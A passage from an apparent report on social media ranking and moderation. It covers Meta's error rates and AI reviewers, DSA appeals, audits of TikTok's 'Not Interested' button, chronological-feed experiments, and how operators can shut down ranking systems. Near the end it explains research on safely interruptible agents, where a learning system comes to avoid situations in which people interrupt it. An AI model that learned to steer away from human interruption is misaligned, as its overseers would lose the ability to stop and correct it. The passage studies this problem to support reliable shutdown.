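Meta later began to publish its precision, estimated from samples of the posts it has acted on. For the third quarter of 2025, Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives precision above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, with at least 36.5 million and 16.2 million wrongful removals respectively, or more than half a million a day in total. Meta stressed that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, which is also true, because most content never comes near the threshold for removal. Neither precision nor the share of all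 content wrongly removed counts the harmful posts that Meta missed, so an operator can improve both just by removing less.

Precision stopped improving on at least one measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the number of false positives more than doubled in the fourth quarter of 2025, although the rate of mistakes was otherwise steady.

### Mistaken account bans

In mid-2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, in some cases after wrongly accusing them of child sexual exploitation. Meta acknowledged a technical error that affected some Facebook groups, but it did not publish a count of wrongly banned accounts, so the scale is unclear.

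Software that checked three billion accounts and wrongly banned only one in 10,000 would close 300,000 of them. Their owners could lose years of photographs, their contacts and sometimes their business, and they may need the same account to appeal. Operators therefore have good reason to require much stronger evidence for banning an account than for removing a post.

### Replacing the reviewers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and give more of the work to newer AI systems. The Financial Times later reported that language models had already replaced about half of the company's human review requests, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for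 some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

Meta claims that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, its systems caught twice as many violations as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If these results hold up, involving a person in every decision would make moderation worse. But Meta has not published the test data or the number of cases. One employee told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts and that oversight is too weak for such a fast rollout.

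The models learn from reviewers' past decisions, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company tests them against its most experienced reviewers. These tests should expose careless labels, but not a misunderstanding that the experienced reviewers share. Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure how much harmful content people see. If the measuring system misses the same harmful content as the moderating system, harm could rise without appearing in the figures.

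TikTok has cut its moderation staff too. More than 400 trust and safety employees left its London offices in 2025, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*, a Romanian news report. It cut about 300 jobs in Dublin in July 2026, and Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) reports another 250 in the United States. Lo's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* notes that the company attributed the July cuts to a reorganisation rather than to AI. Some moderators are contesting their dismissal, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

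TikTok says automated tools made 97% of its removals in early 2026, and that 99% of those came before any user had reported the video. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a harmless video that software removes by mistake also counts as an automated removal, and nobody is likely to have reported it. Moderators told The Independent that the tools had mistaken hand gestures for guns and wall stains for blood, and missed emoji combinations that users choose to avoid detection.

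People can supervise an automated moderation system without reviewing every decision. To estimate an error rate of around 10% to within one percentage point, reviewers need to check only about 3,500 randomly chosen removals, however many the system makes. But a low overall rate can hide a high one for a particular dialect or rule. Separate estimates for 20 rules in 100 languages would take about seven million checks, so an operator has to decide which rules and languages to check more closely.

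### Reasons and appeals under the DSA

Users can correct some mistakes themselves if they know about them. Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to give reasons when it removes or demotes a user's post or suspends an account. The platform must state the facts behind the decision, the rule or law the user supposedly broke, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. The duty does not cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so spam is largely exempt.

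Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the procedure covers harmful posts the platform missed as well as wrongful removals. Small companies are generally exempt. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals.

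Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. The original removal can still be fully automatic. The article sets no rules on how long a person must spend on a complaint or whether they may see the software's recommendation first. A reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour adds little oversight. Meta says people will continue to make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but it doesn't promise this for every removed post. In January 2025 it had said it would add staff to review appeals, as the American digital rights group EFF noted.

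Successful appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. Creators appealed about 3% of YouTube's removals between April and June 2020, and half of those appeals succeeded. If all the removals that weren't appealed were correct, YouTube was wrong about 1.4% of the time. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure was about 50%. The true figure is probably well between the two, since people with a strong case are more likely to appeal but many don't bother. The DSA requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. To find the actual error rate, a platform would need people to review a random sample of all its removals without knowing the original decision.

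## What happens when users turn the ranking down or off?

Operators can change the ranking for everyone, while users can change only their own feeds. Depending on the app, users may be able to reject a video with a button, adjust a slider for a topic, reset their feed or switch to a chronological one. Researchers have tested only some of these controls in experiments.

### The "Not Interested" button

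TikTok users can mark a video as "Not Interested", block keywords or refresh their feed. Some have complained that the "Not Interested" button doesn't work. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the button in TikTok's mobile app with artificial accounts.

Ordinary sock puppets work poorly for this because their histories diverge as soon as TikTok shows them different videos, so the researchers cloned their accounts. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. When they checked the clones' feeds, they found about as many cooking videos as in the original's.

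The researchers trained an account to show an interest in cooking. It searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of these videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then made six clones of the trained account, and each scrolled through another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the videos for the two clones that kept watching them, 16% for the two that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75% for the two that pressed "Not Interested". Compared with continuing to watch, pressing the button reduced cooking videos by 84%, to about the level of an account with no history, but did not remove them entirely.

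In the main experiment, the researchers ran the comparison five times for each of three topics. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and resumed watching it, while their twins kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse if an account that had resumed watching then received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
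|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to tell whether betting differs from cooking. But across all 15 runs, accounts relapsed 11 times after skipping and five times after using the button, so the button's effect seems to last longer.

A relapse isn't always a fault, since a user who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them. But someone trying to give up gambling probably doesn't want a few moments of weakness to bring betting videos back, and TikTok records the same behaviour in both cases. Real users may relapse more slowly than these accounts, which watched every video on the topic, or may reject videos less persistently. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would see effects of the same size.

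### Why viewing can outweigh a click

When a user presses "Not Interested", the operator records the press as another engagement signal. The ranking model can use it to lower its estimate of how likely the user is to watch similar videos. If the user later watches several of them to the end, those newer signals can raise the estimate again.

Suppose a system adds one point to a user's interest in betting for every betting video watched in full and subtracts five for every press of the button. It also halves the total after every 100 videos, because tastes change. A user who starts at zero and presses the button ten times has −50 points. After 200 videos on other subjects, the total is −12.5, and watching 13 betting videos in quick succession would bring it above zero. These numbers are invented, but any system that learns from both clicks and viewing has to weigh one against the other.

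The TikTok accounts watched each video on the topic before pressing the button to reject it, and their feeds still changed. Pressing the button therefore seems to have affected the feeds more than watching the video did. The feeds relapsed only after the accounts had stopped pressing the button.

Filters avoid this problem, because a user who mutes an account on X can't accidentally undo the mute by reading similar posts. But filters are narrower, so a betting video that doesn't contain a blocked word will get through a keyword filter. Kaplan and colleagues did not test TikTok's keyword filters or its refresh option.

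Users also have to find the controls. At the time of the audit, "Not Interested" appeared only in TikTok's Share menu or after a long press on the video. An operator could make the button more prominent and let users choose between "less of this" and "never show me this topic".

### Switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

A chronological feed is a much bigger change because it removes the ranking model's predictions altogether. To study its political effects during the 2020 US election, Princeton political scientist Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta's researchers to put randomly chosen users on a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

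People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and liked, commented and reshared less. Some of their time went to competitors. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports about 2.2 extra hours on TikTok and 5.6 on YouTube over the whole study. This gives operators a commercial reason not to make a chronological feed the default.

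The content changed too, partly for the worse. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. People saw more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences instead.

The rise in untrustworthy posts is probably due to the loss of demotions. Facebook's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, but a chronological feed has no scores to reduce. People who switch off the ranking to escape engagement-driven posts therefore lose this protection too. An operator can still filter posts out of a chronological feed, but it would need stronger evidence to remove a post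 than to demote it.

Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant effect on participants' polarisation, political knowledge or political participation, including voting. They suggested that three months might be too short, and that the result might not hold outside the United States. The chronological group also kept seeing posts from people whose own feeds were still ranked.

### Did Facebook's emergency changes affect the result?

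The comparison group's ranking changed during the experiment because Facebook was introducing its "break glass" measures. Bagchi and colleagues argued that this made the ranked feed look better than it usually was. In the experiment, the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. They attributed a considerable part of this gap to the measures, since the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day.

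The experiment ran for 91 days, and 51 of them fell on or after election day. If the emergency measures caused the entire 24% drop and affected only the ranked feed, then by a rough calculation the gap without them would have been about 32% instead of 41%, and the chronological feed would still have contained more untrustworthy content. But the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently, and false claims about the election may have surged in the same weeks, which would have hidden part of the measures' effect.

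Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking might have produced different results, but they did not report the emergency changes. In September 2024, *Science* published Bagchi's letter with an editorial accepting that these changes may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

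The objection also weakens the finding on attitudes. If Facebook's ranked feed was unusually calm that autumn, comparing it with a chronological feed could have hidden an effect of the normal ranking, although Bagchi and colleagues have no evidence that it did. The Instagram result is also dated. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a far more heavily ranked feed in the summer of 2021, after the experiment ended.

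### Turning X's ranking on and off

The people in Meta's experiment had used ranked feeds before it began. If years of ranking had already influenced them, three months without it might have changed little. To test this, researchers also need to turn the ranking on for people who have been without it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that turned ranking off for some X users and on for others between July and September 2023, without the company's help. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. About 76% said they normally used the ranked For You feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological Following feed. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 85%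 said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table shows all four groups at the end:

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
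| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Followed a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

People who turned the ranking on became more conservative on all three political questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and the differences are statistically significant. On a combined measure of political views, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations. If views follow a bell curve, this would take a person from the exact middle of the group to being more conservative than just over 54% of its members. Their party loyalty and their feelings towards the other party didn't change.

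Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. The test included 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed and 1,206 who started on the chronological one, so it should have detected an opposite shift of the same size. On the combined measure, people who turned the ranking off moved only 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction.

The researchers also recorded what both feeds contained, using a browser extension that some participants installed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones. Liberal posts were more common in both but rose less, from 32.0% to 33.0%. The sources changed more, with posts by news organisations falling from 26.7% to 11.3% and those by political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, so people may have moved because they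 saw more conservative posts, more activists or less news.

X may not have meant its ranking to favour conservatives. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the ranking promotes posts that hold attention, and that in this setting those posts happened to be more conservative. The average post in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average in the chronological feed. In another country or year, the same ranking might move people in a different direction.

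### Do followed accounts explain the difference?

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect lasts because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. The feed shows a user posts by conservative activists, and the user starts to follow some of them. If the user later turns the ranking off, those activists' posts still appear in the chronological feed.

The first part of this explanation has good support. In the 2,387 accounts whose follow lists the researchers could collect, people who had turned the ranking on were more likely to follow conservative activists, with no comparable rise for liberal ones. When the researchers checked what these people would see in the chronological feed, they found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. This difference did not exist before the experiment.

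The results for people who turned the ranking off also fit the explanation. They did not significantly change whom they followed, and the share of conservative posts in their feeds stayed about the same. They saw more posts from news organisations, but this didn't noticeably change their views. However, the feed measurements come from only 599 people, so small changes could have gone unnoticed.

But no participant in the experiment turned the ranking on for seven weeks and then off again. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) nevertheless reports that the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed". The study provides evidence that people's follow lists would carry some of the ranking's influence into a chronological feed, but it didn't measure whether their opinions would stay the same after they switched back.

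The two starting groups also differed before the experiment. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality. People who change the default may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when they lose it.

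People may also keep an opinion after forgetting where they got it, whatever accounts they follow. The ranking's effect may level off. In the table, people who switched to the ranked feed ended up with political views close to those of people who had used it all along. This could be because most of the ranking's influence comes early and then lasts, but it could also be because the starting groups differed.

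A better test would add a group that turns the ranking on and then off, and ask half of its members to unfollow every account they added while it was on. If only that half returned to their earlier views, the added accounts would have been sustaining the new views. If neither half did, the new views would have lasted without those accounts.

Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 study in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation, since leaving a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. But the support is weak because leaving also removes everything else on the platform.

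### What a chronological feed leaves in place

After a user turns off the ranking, its past choices still affect their feed. Suppose someone joined X in 2023, used the ranked feed for three years and followed 200 accounts, half of them after seeing their posts there. Their chronological feed would include posts from the 100 accounts that the ranking had helped to choose. An operator could make the switch more effective by listing these accounts and offering to unfollow them. It should have the necessary records, since it can log which post a user saw before pressing "follow".

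The chronological order is also biased towards accounts that post often. A user who follows 99 friends who each post once a day, and one newspaper that posts 50 times, will get a third of the feed from the newspaper. This may partly explain why news organisations appeared more than twice as often in X's chronological feed as in the ranked one. People who open the app only in the evening will also mostly see what others posted in the evening.

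Whether users are better off without the ranking depends on what they want to avoid. On Facebook, turning it off reduced uncivil posts but increased those from untrustworthy sources. On X, it brought back the news but left the share of conservative posts about the same. People who want less anger in their feed might do better with a ranking trained to reduce it than with none. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends letting users switch between several recommendation systems.

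### If everyone switched

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small group and left everyone else's alone. This is the right way to measure how the switch affects one person, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if a whole country turned off the ranking.

As in an operator's A/B test, the people who write posts had no reason to adapt to the change. Milli and colleagues made this point about Meta's experiment, which couldn't measure how ranking changes what people post.

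If everyone turned the ranking off, posts predicted to draw replies would no longer get extra reach, so some authors might write fewer provocative posts. But frequent posting would increase reach more than it does now, and a publisher that posts ten times a day might start posting 50 times. Facebook's demotions would also stop for everybody at once, so a false post could reach more people at each step of a chain of shares. These effects work in different directions, and their combined size is unknown.

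*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials on social media rest on assumptions that often fail at the scale of a society, and that small or null results have led reviewers to treat concerns about social media as overstated. It recommends combining experiments with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. If an operator suddenly made a change in one country, researchers could gain observational evidence from it, provided they had data from before and after the change and from similar countries where it was not made.

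*Better Feeds* proposes holdouts of at least 12 months, which could show whether attitudes change too slowly for experiments of three months or seven weeks to detect. Twitter's chronological holdout ran for years, but Huszár and colleagues studied what its members saw rather than what they believed.

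## Can a large ranking system be shut down, and what does it take?

A user who turns off ranking changes only their own feed. Only the operator can turn it off for everybody, which can mean anything from reversing a recent change to deleting the ranking model.

| What stops | How | What the operator must have prepared | What it loses | How it restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | Restore the old value of a setting | Settings that the software reads while it runs | The benefits of the change | Apply the change again |
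| The current model | Load an earlier one (rollback) | A saved model and the code that supplies its inputs | What the newer model had learned | Load the newer model once engineers have repaired it |
| The ranking as a whole | Switch to a fallback ranking | A simpler ordering, with enough servers behind it | Personalisation and demotions | Return users to the ranking in stages |
| One feature | Use a kill switch | Code that lets the rest of the app work without the feature | The feature | Reverse the switch |
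| The service in one country | Block users there and withdraw the app | A way to tell where users are | Users and revenue in that country | Unblock users and relist the app |
| The service everywhere | Disconnect or power down the data centres | Controls that work without the service, and a safe order for restarting | The whole service, including private messages | Restore power, data and traffic gradually |
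| The model, permanently | Erase it and every copy | A record of all copies and of models built from it | Everything it had learned | Train a new one |

Engineers routinely cancel single changes. Deleting a model is rarer, and it is harder to complete because copies survive in backups and test systems. An operator also can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, such as those of the miniature model X published in May 2026. If the operator still has the training data, it can train a similar model, so an order to delete a model may need to cover its data too.

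### How Meta turns features off

*Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail the kill switches Meta uses to turn off less important features when its servers are close to overload. Engineers using the system, also called Defcon, add "knobs" to the code, where the software checks a setting and then does either the normal work or a version that uses fewer computing resources. Many companies would call a knob a feature flag, but at Meta a flag takes effect only after a program restarts, while a knob takes effect as the program runs.

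In the paper's worked example, the software normally uses a model to rank the comments under a post, but falls back to listing them by time when engineers turn on the knob.

Changing a knob on Meta's servers takes effect in seconds. Changing one inside the phone app is slower because the change has to reach each phone. An emergency update takes a couple of minutes, a silent notification takes about half an hour, and the app's routine update comes only every six hours.

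Meta groups the knobs into levels. The mildest level should cut a product's demand for computing by 5%, enough to handle a spike on New Year's Eve. The next should cut it by 10%, to cope with the loss of a data centre region, and the most severe by 20%, to cope with a global outage. On 27 October 2022, an unexpected surge in Facebook use coincided with the daily peak. Staff turned on the mildest level at about 6:35 a.m. Pacific time and the next one at 7:15. Facebook stayed up throughout, and staff restored everything at around 8:00.

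Users notice when Meta simplifies its products. When Meta tested all of one product's knobs at the most severe level, people spent 11% less time in the app and interacted 5% less, though they used the News Feed only 1.6% less. Reports of problems also rose during a combined test of several products. Meta tests the knobs on all users for a short time every quarter, which is good evidence that it can simplify parts of its products at full scale. But Meza and colleagues give no example of turning off the main feed's ranking.

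### Why a fallback can fail

A fallback ranking that engineers never use may fail when they need it. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes such a failure from around 2001. Amazon's shopping site had begun to show delivery times beside its products. Each web server kept a cache of these times to avoid querying the central database for each one. If the cache failed, the server was supposed to query the database directly.

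This worked for months, until all the stores failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database at once and locked it up. This took down the entire website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no delivery times.

AWS therefore recommends either doing without fallbacks or using them constantly, so that engineers find their faults during normal operation. Social networks that already offer a chronological feed have an advantage here. In the 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about 24% of the American participants normally used X's chronological feed, so X's engineers would probably notice quickly if it broke. But if the share were the same among all users, moving everyone to that feed would roughly quadruple its load, and it might fail.

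Other parts of the platform may also depend on the ranking. Moderators often review posts in order of expected views, and if the ranking model supplies that forecast, their queue loses its order when the model stops. A team may have started using the model's predictions for notifications without telling anyone. Demotions also stop, so an operator that relies on them would need separate filters ready before switching the ranking off.

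Returning to an older ranking model avoids some of these problems but brings others. A model from three months ago was trained before the latest topics and slang appeared, and it may need an input that another team has since removed or redefined. If the system finds posts by comparing lists of numbers, the old model can't use the lists the new one produced, so engineers have to recalculate them for every current post. They may also have to restore the old score weights, because they tuned the current ones to the new model's predictions. An operator can keep rollback practical by running the previous model on a small share of traffic and continuing to train it.

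### When a stop disables its own controls

Engineers use software to stop and restart programs, and that software can fail along with the programs it controls. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta. A faulty update caused a scheduler, which starts and stops programs in a data centre, to stop programs that should have kept running. One of them stored information the scheduler needed, so the scheduler failed too, and engineers could not use it to undo the update as they normally would have.

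Meta's engineers recovered with a separate tool that can start programs without a scheduler. Meta had released the faulty update in stages, so it affected only one data centre, and engineers sent that centre's user traffic elsewhere. Most users experienced only a short outage. Because staff rarely need the recovery tool, Meta now makes them practise with it in regular drills.

Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) reports a similar problem from exercises in which the company cuts power to an entire region, a group of data centres on one site. The shutdown signals also shut down the control software that was sending them, so some programs never received the signal and kept running. Meta's engineers solved this by letting the control software ignore power-related shutdown signals. They also check continuously for circular dependencies, in which two programs each need the other to be running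 before they can start.

By June 2026 Meta had cut the power to large regions that hold storage, AI and data warehouse systems. It had mostly tested storage and databases this way and was still working towards testing regions that serve live users.

### Who can order a stop, and what does it cost?

Emergency staff at Meta follow a written policy when they use Defcon. They check how close the servers are to overload, decide whether the policy applies, choose a level and enter a command. In a real outage, a lead responder called the incident manager makes the decision. Product teams have already chosen which features can be turned off. They have also written a plain summary of what users will lose at each level, which the press office can use too. Staff practise the procedure in mock emergencies.

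This policy deals with overload, and Meza and colleagues describe no equivalent for a ranking system that is harming people. An incident manager can replace the ranking of comments within minutes to save computing power. But Facebook's civic integrity team had to persuade senior executives before it could use its emergency measures in 2020, and the company kept ranking the feed while engineers spent five months fixing its failed demotions. An operator could write a similar policy for harm, with a named person on duty, a threshold for acting and a fallback that this person may switch on without approval.

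Facebook began rehearsing shutdowns in 2014 with a programme called Project Storm. According to AIwire (2016), its managers first had to overcome inertia, because people preferred to assume that the company would probably cope. The team began with small shutdowns and built up to larger ones. Rehearsals also cost money. Meta keeps spare capacity so that the remaining regions can take over the traffic of one that fails, according to @Scale (2023), an engineering conference it runs. These exercises prepare staff to keep the service running. Shutting it down deliberately and keeping it off would take different preparations, such as notifying users and giving them a way to retrieve their data.

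Operators don't seem to publish how much an hour of shutdown costs them. As a rough guide, a company with revenue of $100 billion a year takes in about $11.4 million in an average hour. Stopping its service for six hours would cost around $68 million, or 0.07% of the year's revenue, and less if advertisers spent the money later. A fallback ranking is cheaper because people keep using the app. If revenue fell by 11%, as time spent did in Meta's test, an hour would cost about $1.3 million. Over months, even a fallback ranking would become expensive, and people who had moved to a competitor might not return.

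Shutting the system down for an hour also affects people who never chose to depend on the ranking. Small businesses lose orders, and anyone who uses the same company's messaging service may lose touch with customers or relatives. This is one reason to build separate switches for the feed and for private messages.

### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook has gone offline worldwide by accident. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command meant to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command instead cut every connection in the backbone, and a bug stopped an audit tool from blocking it. The company declined to give Communications of the ACM more details about the tool.

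The disconnected data centres set off a second failure. Facebook's name servers, the computers that translate "facebook.com" into a network address, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes by which the rest of the internet found them. Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, recorded the outage from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company:

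| Time (UTC) | What Cloudflare observed |
|---|---|
| About 15:40 | A burst of routing changes from Facebook |
| About 15:50 | The name "facebook.com" stops working |
| 15:58 | The routes to Facebook's name servers are gone |
| About 21:00 | Routing activity resumes |
| About 21:20 | The name works again |

Instagram and WhatsApp went down too. The fault also affected engineers' everyday internal tools, as Meta's Francois Richard explained in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022). Facebook apparently had no separate emergency connection to its equipment, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*, and the outage lasted longer because people had to get through data centre security and work on site.

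Engineers then couldn't switch everything back on at the same time, because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sharp rise could have damaged electrical systems, according to the company's account quoted by Network King. The Storm exercises had taught staff how to restore services safely, although Facebook had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone.

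The effects spread to other companies. Apps and people kept trying to reconnect, and Martinho and Strickx reported that name servers around the world were handling 30 times as many queries as usual. Traffic to Twitter and Signal rose as people looked for alternatives.

The Facebook outage showed that a service of this size can go offline for about six hours and return. It is weak evidence of how long a deliberate shutdown would take or how much disruption it would cause, because staff who planned one could keep their own tools connected, close the service in stages and stop the apps from repeatedly trying to reconnect. The ranking system was also working normally before the outage, and users seem to have lost access to it without anyone switching it off. The outage therefore provides little evidence about whether Facebook could run without the ranking system.

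### TikTok's withdrawal from the United States

TikTok's US shutdown in January 2025 was deliberate. A law of April 2024 banned the app in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. A timeline in the University of Queensland's *TikTok's future still unclear in wake of US ban* (2025) puts the shutdown at around 11 p.m. on 18 January, an hour before the ban took effect. Fortune's *TikTok goes dark for US users, disappears from app stores* (2025) reported that night that Americans who opened the app saw a notice about the law and that the app had disappeared from app stores.

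At about 10 a.m. the next day, Donald Trump, who would take office on 20 January, promised an order to extend the deadline. TikTok had announced its return by 2:12 p.m. Eastern time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *TikTok Goes Dark, Restarts After Executive Order Commitment From Trump* (2025). Rolling Stone India's *TikTok Returns in U.S. After Going Dark Ahead of Ban Deadline* reports that the blackout lasted about 14 hours.

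TikTok's fourteen-hour shutdown in the United States shows that an operator can close its service to an entire country at a chosen time and reopen it the next day. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *TikTok thanks Trump after it begins restoring service to US users* (2025), TikTok counted more than 170 million American users and seven million small businesses. But the app kept running in other countries, which must have made it easier to restore. There seems to be no public engineering account of the shutdown, so it's unclear whether TikTok switched off any ranking software or just refused requests from American users. The shutdown was also too short to show how a lasting one would affect the people and businesses that depend on the app.

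The companies that carried TikTok partly controlled whether it could run. TikTok said it was restoring service in agreement with its service providers, after Trump assured them they would face no penalties. Fortune (2025) reported that his promised order would also remove their liability. Even then, the app worked only for people who still had it on their phones, because Apple's App Store still listed it as unavailable, according to Hypebeast's *Service Returns to TikTok After App Goes Dark in U.S*.

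### What a system can learn from being interrupted

Interrupting a system that learns from experience can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning. In its example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut down the robot and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, working outside then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its owner still considers the outside work more important.

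Whether this happens depends on how the system calculates the value of an action. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the total future reward of each action, which they call its Q value. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × Q(best action available next)

Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(action actually taken next)

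Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. An interruption forces the system to take a particular next action, often a poor one. Under Sarsa, a poor action's low value reduces the estimate for the previous step. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, even if the system was not free to take it, so the interruption leaves the target unchanged.

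Orseau and Armstrong use a small example, which could describe a feed, to prove that Sarsa has this flaw. Suppose a provocative video earns 1 point, a calm one earns 0.9, and γ is 0.5. Without interruptions, showing only provocative videos is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, and showing only calm ones is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Now suppose staff override the system's next choice at least half the time after each provocative video, and the override earns nothing. Provocative videos are then worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to show calm videos, while Q-learning still values provocative ones at 2 and chooses them whenever staff don't override it.

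A system is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning meets this definition. Sarsa also meets it after a small change, which is to calculate the learning target from the action the system would have chosen instead of the one people forced on it. The proofs assume that the number of situations is finite and that the system keeps trying every action in each one. Interruptions must also sometimes fail at first and become certain only gradually, or the system might never explore enough to find the best behaviour.

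### Does the result apply to feeds?

It applies most directly to systems trained for long-term reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes one such system, SlateQ, which its developers tested on live YouTube traffic. SlateQ can learn with Sarsa-type updates or with full Q-learning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), so two versions of it could respond differently to interruptions. The proofs don't apply to either version, because a feed with millions of users and videos rarely repeats a situation. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating values, can be made safe as easily.

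Many ranking models, including X's, predict a user's immediate reactions. They don't estimate future reward, so an interruption can't distort that estimate, but it still changes their training data. If a platform fell back to chronological order for a week, the newest records would mostly contain reactions to recent posts by frequent posters. Engineers could delete that week's records, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted periods from the data is likely to introduce a bias too.

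Their definition also assumes that the reward is correct and that the model should learn nothing from interruptions. An operator that overrides a model's promotion of provocative videos probably thinks the reward is wrong. It may want the model to learn to avoid such videos, but a safely interruptible model would promote them again as soon as the overrides stopped. When the interruption is a rehearsal or a power cut, the operator does want the model to learn nothing from it. The operator therefore has to decide which interruptions should count as feedback and label them in the training data.

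### Are these systems too entrenched to stop?

Some people argue that nobody will use a shutdown switch, even if one exists. The operator's income depends on the ranking, and advertisers, creators and small businesses depend on it too. Other software has been built around it, and the executives who could order a shutdown are accountable for the revenue it would cost. TikTok sued two weeks after the law against it was signed, and its eventual blackout ended within a day, with help from an incoming president. On this view, operators know that a government threatening to shut down such a system is bluffing.

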